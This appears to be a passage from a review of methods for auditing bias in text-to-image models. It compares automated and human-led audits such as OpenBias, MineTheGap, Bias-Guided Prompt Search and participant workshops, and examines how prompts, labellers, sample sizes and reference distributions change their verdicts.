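OpenBias proposed only 19 distinct biases for the 200 prompts, which came from the researchers' own search, 50 for each of four models. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", OpenBias considered the type of animal and the basket's material but discarded both because the prompt specified them. MineTheGap's variations put the basket in a rustic cabin, among succulents or on a stone wall.

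These examples show gaps in OpenBias, but the comparison favours MineTheGap, whose score selected the 200 prompts. The researchers did not count how many of OpenBias's findings their method misses. OpenBias was also designed for large collections of captions. If Cohen and colleagues kept its 30-caption minimum, few attributes would meet it across 200 prompts on very different subjects.

OpenBias's results are easier to use when one of its questions covers the relevant attribute. For example, it can report the percentage of images in which a model drew yellow trains. MineTheGap reports a score and four sentences, so an auditor who wants a frequency still has to define an attribute and label the images.

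### Bias-Guided Prompt Search

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, also search for prompts, but they choose the attributes in advance. For example, their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, looks for prompts that don't mention gender but produce mostly images of men.

The language model Mistral 7B builds a prompt a word or part of a word at a time. At each step, the program compares up to 100 partial prompts and keeps the ten with the highest value of

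log(probability of the text) + λ × log(predicted probability of a man)

The first term favours natural wording. The second comes from a classifier that predicts gender from the image model's internal activity before the image is finished, with its results averaged over ten noise samples. A higher λ gives more weight to bias. Each prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on an H100 data-centre graphics processor.

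The table compares three sets of prompts: ones that Mistral wrote without guidance, ones it wrote when told to subtly favour men or women, and ones from the search with λ = 100. All are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or versions of it with less gender bias. Before measuring the results, the researchers removed prompts that revealed the person's gender.

| Model and target | Plain prompts | Told to favour the target | Search |
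|---|---|---|---|
| Original, men | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Original, women | 27% | 46% | 66% |
| Retrained to reduce bias, men | 59% | 73% | 76% |
| Retrained to reduce bias, women | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Corrected during generation, men | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| Corrected during generation, women | 56% | 65% | 71% |

The retrained model drew 49% men for a standard set of occupation prompts, so an audit using only those prompts would have judged it balanced. But the search was barely better than a simple instruction at finding the model's remaining bias, and it was less effective than the instruction on two newer models, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers used only one noise sample for those two models to save computing time, which may have weakened the search.

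Adding a small detail to a prompt can substantially change the gender balance of the images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 58% of artists as men, but 79% when the prompt included "focusing intently". With "ethereally beautiful", 84% were women. The search also worked for prompts about people with objects, in places and doing activities, which occupation prompts do not cover.

The search sometimes increases bias by producing prompts that reveal gender. For this reason, the researchers removed 17% of the prompts for men and 16% of those for women in the original model with λ = 100. One published example that favoured women still mentions a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being".

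Bias-Guided Prompt Search can discover that a detail affects gender even if nobody suspected it, but its classifiers recognise only gender, race and age, so it cannot detect that every dog is on grass. MineTheGap can detect that, but it may miss race and age because Llama's variations often don't mention them. For example, none of the 15 doctor variations mentions either. When Cohen and colleagues told Llama to vary gender, race and age, their search found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew only men for a firefighter prompt and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only white toddlers with light hair.

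### The language model's idea of variety

MineTheGap can detect a missing variation only if Llama generates it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may itself be biased. Some variations also contradict the prompt. For "A landmark in daylight", Llama's variations included a monument in the rain and a cityscape in artificial light. An image model that followed the prompt would not produce the second, and the score would count its absence as bias.

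Narrow variations cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the three nurse variations were "a nurse on a ward", "a nurse working on a ward" and "a nurse at work on a ward", and the images showed three very different nurses on wards. CLIP might give all nine pairs a similarity of 0.30. The score would then be 0.30 / 0.30 = 1.00, lower than the 1.04 for the identical female nurses.

A low score can therefore mean that the variations are alike, whatever the images show. A search for the lowest scores will tend to find such prompts. For "A lioness walking in tall grass", one of the examples that OpenBias supposedly missed, the published variations have the lioness "strolling", "navigating" and "moving" through tall grass, so they add almost no detail that an image could lack.

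Research on text suggests that language models often offer less variety than people do. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 language models with people in 13 languages. Two answers to the same open-ended question had an average similarity of 0.657 when they came from different people, 0.750 when they came from different models and 0.857 when they came from the same model. This evidence applies only indirectly to MineTheGap, which uses a single request for 15 different variations. Cohen and colleagues found that searches using three different language models produced fairly similar prompts, but this is less reassuring given the similarity between models, because the three may share the same gaps.

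People also disagree about what should vary. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, showed participants images of people at a table with laptops and books, and asked what they would like to change. One wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted different ethnicities. A single list of variations, even one written by a person, cannot represent all of these preferences.

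### Differences that CLIP barely registers

CLIP may also fail to distinguish variations that mean different things. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one detail in written scene descriptions and measured how much CLIP's representation of the text changed. The average similarity between the old and new representations was 0.943 when a colour changed, but 0.992 when a spatial relation changed, such as from "on" to "beneath".

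Those descriptions had up to five sentences, while MineTheGap's variations are short. Garg and Shani also tested single sentences, using a simple classifier to identify the changed word. For colour, the classifier's margin over chance with CLIP's representation was 98% of its margin with plain word counts, but for spatial relations it was only 52%. CLIP therefore retains some spatial information in short texts, but much less reliably than colour.

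If CLIP cannot tell "a cat on a table" from "a cat beneath a table", a varied set of images and a uniform one will get similar scores, possibly both close to 1, so the varied set could look biased. This also matters for the list of missing variations, since "spatial relationships" is one of the 15 categories Gemini proposed.

Another way to look for missing attributes is to examine the image model itself. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, object that the attributes found by methods such as OpenBias depend largely on the assumptions of outside models. They break the image model's internal activity into features and rank each one by

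minority score = distinctiveness × (1 − frequency)

A feature's frequency is the share of images in which it is active. Its distinctiveness is how much the images that activate it differ from the average image. The method rescales both to between 0 and 1. In images of doctors, it identified women and people in suits as rare.

*RAIGen* doesn't need a language model to propose "female doctor". But it also uses CLIP, to measure distinctiveness, and it needs access to the image model's internal activity, which commercial services do not provide. It also excludes anything the model never generates. For each feature, it outputs a set of images, and someone has to work out what they have in common.

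## Associations found by people looking at the images

Some researchers look through a model's images before deciding what to count. They can notice who is helping whom, whether a place looks poor or modern, and what never appears.

### Black doctors and white children

Photographs of aid work often show a white doctor or volunteer with suffering Black children, a cliché that critics call the "white saviour". In *Reflections before the storm* (2023), a commentary in The Lancet Global Health, Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse the cliché by giving Midjourney 5.1 prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children".

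Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Midjourney for images of Black African doctors treating white children. The children were almost always Black, and by Alenichev's estimate the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 images. Midjourney could draw Black African doctors or suffering white children when prompted for each separately. In 150 images of HIV patients, 148 of the patients were Black. When the researchers asked for traditional African healers helping white children, 25 of the 152 images showed white men in beads and bold prints. Only one image in the experiment showed a Black figure caring for a white child.

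Ethox, a bioethics centre at the University of Oxford, writes that the team ended up with hundreds of images of white saviours and Black suffering. The counts support "Black suffering" better than "white saviours". White doctors appeared in about 6% of the images, so Midjourney usually kept the Black doctor and made the suffering child Black as well.

Alenichev told the outlet that he had not designed a rigorous study. The failures may have another cause, since image models sometimes confuse the attributes of two people in one picture, whatever those attributes are. Generating the same number of images for "white doctors providing care for Black suffering children" would help show whether this caused the failures. Such confusion would not explain the results for couples in the audit by Luo and colleagues, where models could mostly draw a white husband with an East Asian wife but not an East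 Asian husband with a white wife.

Midjourney also produced the cliché when the prompt did not mention race. Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, show two images generated from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". One is a white saviour scene, and the other has an elephant in place of the doctor. They trace such images to decades of films, tourist advertising and charity appeals that present Africa as a place of wildlife and misery. This explanation is plausible, but they could not check it because Midjourney's training data is not public.

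Aid organisations use generated images because hiring a photographer can cost thousands of dollars and takes several days of planning, whereas generating an image takes minutes and requires nobody's consent. In 2023, the World Health Organization confirmed to reporters that it had used Midjourney for an anti-tobacco picture of a Black child in dirty clothes, standing alone in a ploughed field.

By October 2025, Alenichev had collected more than 100 generated images of extreme poverty from social media campaigns, according to The Guardian's *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*. They showed scenes such as cracked earth and children with empty plates. Campaigners had selected these images, so the collection shows what people publish, not how often a model produces such scenes by default.

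### Why a count of race misses the pattern

The white saviour cliché depends on the roles people have in a scene. *Equitable imagery in global health* criticises aid pictures for often showing people in poorer countries as passive recipients and organisations from rich countries as the providers of expertise. A count of people by race does not record who gives help and who receives it.

Suppose three models each draw 100 pictures of one doctor treating one child:

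| What the 100 pictures show | White people | White doctors | White doctor treating a Black child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white doctor and a Black child in all 100 | 50% | 100% | 100 pictures |
| A white doctor and a Black child in 50, the reverse in 50 | 50% | 50% | 50 pictures |
| Two white people in 50, two Black people in 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 pictures |

All three models have a severity of 0 for race. Recording each person's role distinguishes the first model from the other two, but an auditor has to record the pair in each picture to tell those two apart. Location needs a separate label, because a picture of a white doctor in a London clinic and a picture of a white doctor among grazing giraffes can show the same pair.

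In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) quantified associations between roles and demographics. ChatGPT wrote short stories about pastors, rappers, judges and poets without mentioning anyone's demographics, and DALL·E 3 illustrated them in 80 images. Ferreira labelled the main figure in each image by hand and noted whether any women or non-white people appeared in the background.

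| | Main figure | At least one in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4 of 80 images | 60 of 80 images |
| Non-white people | 8 of 80 images | 25 of 80 images |

Ferreira concludes that women and non-white people appeared much more often as onlookers than as main figures. But the two columns are not directly comparable, because an image has one main figure and sometimes dozens of onlookers. If non-white people made up 10% of onlookers, the same as their share of main figures, about 34% of images with four onlookers would include at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). The observed figure was 31%, so these counts do not show that non-white people were more common in the background. The evidence is stronger for women, because the same assumption would require about 27 onlookers per image to reach the observed 75%. The share of onlookers who are women would be a better measure.

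Ferreira also noticed a pattern in the images that he had not planned to count. The only non-white poet was performing at a "cultural festival", while the poets in cafes and radio studios were white. One image cannot establish an association, but it suggests which settings to test.

### What South Asian participants objected to

People from the group depicted may recognise problems that a researcher from elsewhere would miss. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh to judge images from four models, including DALL·E and Stable Diffusion.

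The researchers recruited participants through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own contacts. Of the 219 people who replied, they invited 52, leaving out anyone who knew a country only as a tourist or worked for a large technology company. The final group included 17 academic researchers and nine people who worked in museums, the arts or similar fields.

Each participant joined two 90-minute discussions with people from the same country. Between the discussions, participants suggested subjects and prompts, which the researchers developed into 120 prompts. Each participant then reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts and described what the models had done well or badly.

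Some objections were about subjects the models did not recognise. Participants found it particularly frustrating that the models could imitate Monet and Picasso but not famous South Asian artists such as Sadequain. For "Heer Ranjha", a love story set in rural Punjab, one model drew a lone man dressed like a king.

Other objections were about defaults. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and "South Asian family" produced clothes that Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants considered Indian. Images for Bangladeshi Language Day contained Hindi text, although the holiday honors Bengali.

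Participants also objected to the tone of images and to what was missing, problems that a count of the people shown would not reveal. A Pakistani participant wanted to see Peshawar's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". A Dalit academic from India, who belongs to a group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, noticed that images of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but no songs, dances or celebrations.

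The findings depended on who viewed the images. Participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes about Dalits in detail, while other participants did not identify them. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis spoke more forcefully than Indians about the tendency to treat India as the whole of South Asia. Qadri and colleagues required participants to speak English, and they acknowledge that the group may largely reflect urban, upper-class views, so it probably missed other problems.

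The study cannot show how common any of these problems were, because the researchers chose prompts to test cultural knowledge and showed only the first two images from each model. They warn against using the results to judge any model. The models are several generations old, but the objections are still useful for deciding what to check in newer ones.

### "Thick" evaluation

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that most audits are thin, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, because they count visible features without examining what an image means to the people it depicts. In Ryle's example, a thin description of a wink records that someone closed one eye, while a thick one explains what the wink meant to the people involved.

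For this study, local research partners recruited 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India, and advised on which social differences mattered in each country. Participants wrote prompts from their own experience, usually combining an identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women outside a mosque in Lahore. They judged the resulting images alone, then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined, and afterwards identified five standards in what participants said:

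| Standard | What it asks | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look right? | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the wrong form |
| Missingness | Are expected things absent? | No beaches, post offices or railway stations in Sri Lankan scenes |
| Specificity | Does a detail belong to this group or region? | A sari looked northern Indian instead of Marathi |
| Coherence | Do the parts of the scene fit together? | People went boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
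| Connotation | What does the image imply? | Beards on every man recalled Western stereotypes of Pakistanis |

Coherence is closest to the associations discussed so far. One participant objected to the combination of boats and a gurdwara, though neither is unusual alone. Recognizing that a combination is wrong requires local knowledge, which people could not always put into words. Several said only that an image had a certain "vibe" or "energy".

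Participants also disagreed about what they wanted the images to show. In Pakistan, one woman defended pictures of women in traditional clothes because most women in a bazaar dress that way. Another participant wanted at least one of the four images to show a modern woman. A third said officials would want flattering pictures of the country, but the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles.

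A participant from Kashmir pointed out that including Muslims adds diversity where they are a minority, but that they are the majority in Kashmir. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions too. An auditor who used one reference distribution for every place could therefore give a model a better score for repeating the local default.

Discussion can fill gaps in an individual's knowledge. In one workshop, participants learned that the festival of Nauroz involves egg-breaking contests in Skardu and music and sports elsewhere. One of them had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. But discussion also makes results harder to repeat, because participants influence each other and another group might reach a different view. Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is slow and hard to scale, and recommend using it alongside counting. They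 suggest that counting works best for incorrectness, because an image of the Lotus Tower, for example, can be compared with the real building.

### A list of codes fixed in advance

Human labellers can also work from a closed list. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) preregistered their audit, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In March and April 2025, they generated 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, in two rounds four weeks apart.

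One researcher labelled each person in the 576 images whose prompts didn't specify a gender as a man or a woman. A second researcher labelled a fifth of the images and agreed every time. The table shows the share of women in the 64 images for each combination of prompt and platform.

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48% | 88% | 84% |
| Warm person | 45% | 81% | 88% |
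| Competent person | 28% | 0% | 42% |

The researchers had expected more men than women for "person" and found the opposite. They had recorded that expectation in advance, so they could not later change it to fit the results. The shared method also makes the platforms easy to compare, unlike the discussions with South Asian participants.

The other 768 images came from prompts for "a man" or "a woman". Weinmann and colleagues planned to record whether each person smiled, but everyone in the DALL·E 3 images did and almost nobody in the Midjourney images did. They therefore switched to measuring how far the lips curved on smiling faces, and found stronger smiles on women. The change was sensible, but they made it after seeing the images, so the result needs confirmation on new ones.

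Software measured the size and tilt of the faces. Men's faces filled 13% of the image on average and women's 10%, while women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees and men by 5.6. But Stable Diffusion XL drew men's and women's faces at the same size, and Midjourney showed no significant difference in tilt.

The researchers noticed other patterns that their codes did not cover. People of colour were rare in almost all conditions, and no image showed a visibly disabled person. Only Midjourney produced some variety in body type. The study gives no percentages for these patterns, so they cannot be compared with results from other models. The researchers also suspected that the prompt "warm person" had sometimes produced people in woolly hats. If so, some of those images showed physical warmth instead of friendliness, which the gender labels could not reveal.

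In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, 12 raters labelled sex, age, weight, and race and ethnicity in 9,060 images of patients with 29 diseases. The study found that white people and people of normal weight were overrepresented. Its labels did not cover whether an image showed a hospital. *Visualizing cancer and survivorship with generative AI* took a more open-ended look at images of cancer and found that hospitals, treatment equipment and visible effects on the body were largely absent unless the prompt requested them.

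### Turning an observation into a measured attribute

The association between head tilt and gender also began as an observation. In 1976, the sociologist Erving Goffman described head tilt as a sign of low dominance that women display more than men. Psychologists later measured it in paintings from the 14th to the 20th century, and Weinmann and colleagues used software to measure it in generated portraits. On 30 images, the software's angles matched hand measurements almost perfectly.

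An auditor could treat the newer observations similarly:

| Observation | What to record in a later audit |
|---|---|
| White doctors treat Black children | The race of the person giving help and of the person receiving it, in each image |
| Sri Lankan scenes lack beaches | The share of images that show a beach |
| Saris have the wrong regional style | The region of each sari, as judged by people who know the styles |
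| Dalit life consists of hardship | The share of images that show work, celebration, art or protest |

Auditors then need new images to check whether the original pattern was due to chance. They also need a reference distribution. Many pictures of Sri Lanka should show no beach, so the absence of beaches in generated images is stronger evidence of bias if photographs by Sri Lankans show them much more often.

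Labels for tone and meaning are harder to combine. Suppose 13 people judge an image of Dalit life, and only the one Dalit participant sees a demeaning stereotype. A majority vote would record the image as harmless, even though the person who knows the subject best objected. Reporting answers by group would preserve the objection, but an auditor would first have to know that caste matters and recruit enough Dalit participants to tell whether others share it.

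## How the design of an audit changes its verdict

Auditors can reach different verdicts on the same kind of model because they choose different prompts, attributes, labellers and reference distributions. For example, *GRADE* and *MineTheGap* rate newer models as less varied than older ones, whereas *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-purpose models are becoming less biased. The table compares the main audits, including *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), which tests how emotion words change the people in the images.

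| Audit | Prompts | Attributes | Labeller | Reference distribution | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (4o) | People, alone and in groups | Gender, race, skin tone | Automatic, unnamed | In practice, an even mix | More varied than DALL·E 3, but still mostly male |
| Luo and colleagues | 47,040 descriptions of people | Sex, age, race | Specially trained VQA model | Labour statistics, world population | Most models furthest from the reference on race |
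| *OpenBias* | Captions of photographs | Proposed by Llama 2 | LLaVA | Equal shares | Defaults for objects as well as people |
| Rassin and colleagues (*GRADE*) | 600 prompts about everyday things | Proposed by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Equal shares | Newer models less varied |
| Choi and colleagues | Products "for" a group | Four fixed, four proposed by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | The same product with no group named | Naming a group changes the product |
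| Girrbach and colleagues | Activities, places, objects, jobs | Gender | Image-analysis software | None | Women in care, men in technical work |
| *IMPLICIT-Bench* | Scenes based on recorded stereotypes | One contrast per scene | VQA models | Prompts naming each attribute | Strong defaults can override requests |
| *MineTheGap* | Found by a search | No fixed list | CLIP | Variations written by Llama 3.1 | Newer models less varied |
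| Qadri and colleagues (2025) | Written by participants | No fixed list | Participants | Local knowledge | Wrong regional details, missing things, unwelcome tone |
| Vice and colleagues | 100 objects | Objects nobody requested | Captioning model, classifier | The objects in the prompt | General-purpose models improving |
| Wei and colleagues | A person, with or without an emotion | Gender, race, age, attractiveness | FairFace, other classifiers | World population, neutral prompt | Emotion words change who appears |

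### Are newer models more or less biased?

Vice and colleagues audited 103 downloadable models released between August 2022 and December 2024, using a later version of their 2023 captioning method. Each model generated three images for each of 100 objects. A captioning model described the images, and the researchers calculated three numbers:

- **Hallucination (H)** is 1 minus the number of objects that appear in both the prompt and the caption, divided by the number that appear in either. If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the caption also mentions a knife and a plate, H is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.
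- **Distribution (D)** measures how evenly the unrequested objects are spread. It is the area under a curve of their frequencies, sorted from most to least common and rescaled to run from 1 to 0. A higher value means a more even spread.
- **Miss rate (M)** is the share of images in which a classifier does not recognise the requested object.

combined score = −[ln D + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

A lower combined score means less bias. The table gives results for some well-known models.

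| Model | Released | Distribution | Hallucination | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | August 2022 | 11.73 | 0.562 | −1.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 11.80 | 0.535 | −1.69 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 8.65 | 0.508 | −1.45 |
| SDXL Turbo | November 2023 | 8.08 | 0.549 | −1.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 11.58 | 0.494 | −1.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | October 2024 | 14.05 | 0.505 | −1.94 |

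The combined score improved by 0.13 between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 Large, entirely because the hallucination score improved. The newer model mainly added fewer unrequested objects. Its distribution score got slightly worse.

Adding fewer objects does not make images more varied. If a model drew one red apple on a bare table every time, its hallucination score would be a perfect 0, but *GRADE* would count the apple's colour as a default. Vice and colleagues could not have detected that default, because they removed common colour words from the captions. They also pooled the unrequested objects from all 100 prompts, so a model that put a knife beside every apple and a tree behind every bird could appear to have an even spread of objects.

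The audits are mostly compatible, since a newer model can follow the prompt more closely and still make the requested object look the same each time. They partly agree on SDXL and SDXL Turbo, which had a less even spread of objects than Stable Diffusion 1.4 and which *GRADE* also found less varied. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed the opposite pattern, but *GRADE* tested an earlier version of Stable Diffusion 3.

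The reported trend also depends on how the researchers grouped the models. They classified SDXL as a photo-realism model, so its poor score does not count toward the general-purpose group's results. Art and anime models became more biased over time by this measure, often because their developers had trained them to draw a particular style or character. Anime models missed the requested object in 8.3% of images on average, compared with 0.2% for general-purpose models. Someone who downloads a model to draw anime characters may not consider this a fault.

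### One word in the prompt

Wei and colleagues used the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing", with one of six emotions or none. Four models from Western developers and four from Chinese developers each generated 1,000 faces for each of the seven versions, or 56,000 in all. The researchers used FairFace to label gender, race and age.

With no emotion in the prompt, 80.3% of the faces appeared to be aged 20 to 39 and 7.5% appeared to be 40 to 59. Adding "angry" changed these shares to 40.4% and 53.8%. Adding "disgusted" raised the share of white faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and lowered the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. An auditor who used only angry faces would conclude that the models' output skews towards middle-aged people, while one who used the neutral prompt would find a strong skew towards young adults.

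About 58% of the neutral faces were male, compared with 74% of the sad faces and 73% of the fearful ones. A common human stereotype instead associates sadness and fear with women. Happiness changed the demographic mix least.

When the prompt included the word "disgusted", the share of faces that software rated low in attractiveness rose from 3.4% to 46%. This result is harder to interpret, because a disgusted expression may lower anyone's rating.

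The language of the prompt can matter as much as the emotion. Kolors, one of the Chinese models, drew women in 46.2% of its images for the English neutral prompt but only 0.3% for a Chinese version, though neither prompt specified gender. The other three Chinese models showed no such change.

Small changes in the wording of occupation prompts can also reverse a result. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that Stable Diffusion mostly drew men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work".

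### Separate attributes and combinations

Wei and colleagues also counted combinations of gender, race and age in the neutral images. Black women under 40 made up 1.3% of the faces on average. The researchers expected 5.27%, which they calculated by multiplying the shares of people under 40, women and Black people in the world population. The true share is probably higher, since Africa's population is younger than the world average.

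Some models show this gap only because they generate few or no Black people. SANA generated none, which an auditor could see by counting race alone. To find a gap that separate counts would miss, an auditor can multiply the model's own shares for each attribute and compare the product with the observed share of images that combine those attributes.

| Model | Women | Black people | Young Black women, expected from the model's own shares | Young Black women, observed |
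|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17.2% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 36.0% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 6.4% |

The clearest case is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which drew six young Black women when its separate shares of young people, Black people and women implied about 23. FLUX.1-schnell drew 19 instead of about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Wan2.1 drew more young Black women than the world-population figure but fewer than its own shares implied, so whether an audit finds them overrepresented or underrepresented depends on which baseline it uses.

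### The answer list and the labeller

An auditor can change a severity score without changing any images. Suppose a model draws five red cars and five blue ones:

| Colours on the answer list | Labels for the ten cars | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | 5 red, 5 blue | 0.00 |
| Red, scarlet, blue, navy | 3 red, 2 scarlet, 5 blue | 0.26 |
| Red, blue, green, white | 5 red, 5 blue | 0.50 |
| Bright, neutral | 10 bright | 1.00 |

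Adding green and white to the answer list raises the severity from 0 to 0.5, because a longer list has a larger divisor. Broad categories can also hide variety, and near-synonyms can make the answers look more varied than they are. Severity scores are therefore comparable only between audits that use the same answer list.

A longer list of races would not necessarily give better results. Wei and colleagues combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into "Others" because FairFace often misclassified them. The 19 people who checked a sample of faces also confused these groups with one another, but identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time. The shorter list makes the labels more reliable, but it cannot show whether a model draws Indian people and leaves out Latino people.

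Labellers can also disagree when they use the same list. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, two VQA models detected stereotypes in 52.5% and 37.0% of the same neutral images.

The question put to the labeller can also affect the verdict. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) had 13 commercial models generate one image each for 75 occupation prompts. Software from Aymara, Contreras's employer, then checked whether each image broke the rule "Do not generate images in which the person performing the job is a man." A surgeon with a hidden face does not clearly break that rule, so the software could count the image with those of women. The effect was probably small, because a human rater agreed with the software on 135 of 140 images.

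### How many images are enough?

If a model draws men and women equally often, three images will all show the same gender 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). Ten images will do so 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰).

Small samples also raise the average severity. The table shows the average severity an auditor would find for a model with no gender bias.

| Images per prompt | Chance that all show the same gender | Average severity |
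|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.04 |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 0.01 |

Adding prompts does not remove this problem, and with three images for each of 1,000 prompts, the average would still be about 0.31. The auditor could pool the images before calculating severity, but that would hide prompts with opposite defaults. Longer answer lists make the problem worse. With ten images and seven equally likely values, average severity is about 0.18. Comparisons between models are safer if each model generates the same number of images.

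Contreras generated one image per prompt and so had to pool prompts to estimate demographic shares. Each model received 25 prompts for male-dominated jobs, 25 for female-dominated jobs and 25 for jobs without a strong stereotype. With only 25 images in each group, the margin of error can reach 20 percentage points either way.

The best result in that audit is therefore uncertain. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of images for male-dominated jobs and in 37.5% for female-dominated ones. Contreras found no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.89). A simple test of these two shares alone gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the audit does not establish that the stereotype has no effect on Nova Canvas's images.

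Refusals can reduce the sample further. Amazon's Titan Image Generator v2 refused nine of the 25 prompts for male-dominated jobs. Of the 16 images it produced, 12 (75%) showed men. If the nine refused prompts had also produced images of men, the share would have been 84%.

### Equal shares or labour statistics?

The results from Contreras show how a model can look fair by one standard and unfair by another.

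| Model | Men in female-dominated jobs | Men in other jobs without a strong stereotype | Men in male-dominated jobs | Men overall | Amplification relative to US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 | 4% | 40% | 96% | 46.7% | +43.8% |
| Recraft V3 | 24% | 96% | 100% | 73.3% | +19.9% |
| Nova Canvas | 37.5% | 44% | 64% | 48.6% | −58.5% |

Gen-4 comes close to an equal split overall because its nearly all-male and nearly all-female jobs cancel out. But it exaggerates the difference between those jobs more than any other model in the audit. For each of the two stereotyped groups of jobs, amplification is

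amplification = (model's share of men − 0.5) / (workforce share of men − 0.5) − 1

In the US workforce, men hold on average 81.1% of the male-dominated jobs and 17.0% of the female-dominated ones. Gen-4's amplification is therefore 0.46 / 0.311 − 1, or 48%, for the male-dominated jobs. For the female-dominated jobs it is −0.46 / −0.330 − 1, or about 40%. The average is 44%.

The workforce figures are uncertain too. Contreras had four language models look up the labour statistics and used the median of their answers. For male-dominated jobs, the 13 image models together drew 11.9 percentage points more men than the US figures and 8.5 points more than the global ones. For female-dominated jobs, they drew fewer men than either reference, but the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence that the models amplify stereotypes is therefore stronger for male-dominated jobs than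 for female-dominated ones.

Wei and colleagues found a similar effect for race. Some Western models drew far too many white people compared with the world population, but FLUX and SANA were closer to the populations of the United States and Europe. Most of the Chinese models still drew too few Asian people compared with China's population. The preference for young adults remained whichever population the researchers used for comparison.

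### The bias amplification paradox

An audit can also compare a model's outputs with its training data. Because a model learns to imitate its training images, it might be expected to reproduce their biases without amplifying them. Seshadri and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on LAION.

For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts. They compared these with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

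amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. Across all occupations, amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 12.57 points.

The prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. It appeared in the captions for 68% of the images of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women appeared in 40% of the engineer images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the rest. The model's output therefore matched the training images whose captions were most like the prompts, which were the ones that didn't mention gender.

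The table shows how the average changed as the researchers selected more comparable captions.

| Training captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Those that don't mention gender | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| Those most similar to the prompt that don't mention gender | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

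When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the problem because many of the captions specified a gender. For captions that did not, amplification was 2.05 points, still significantly above zero.

Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing different kinds of text. Smith and colleagues cite the 25% and 10% for engineers as an example of amplification in their survey, but the difference disappears when the captions omit gender. A user who types "an engineer" still sees women in only one image in ten, but the finding suggests a different remedy. Seshadri and colleagues recommend collecting or rewriting captions to more closely resemble the prompts people use.

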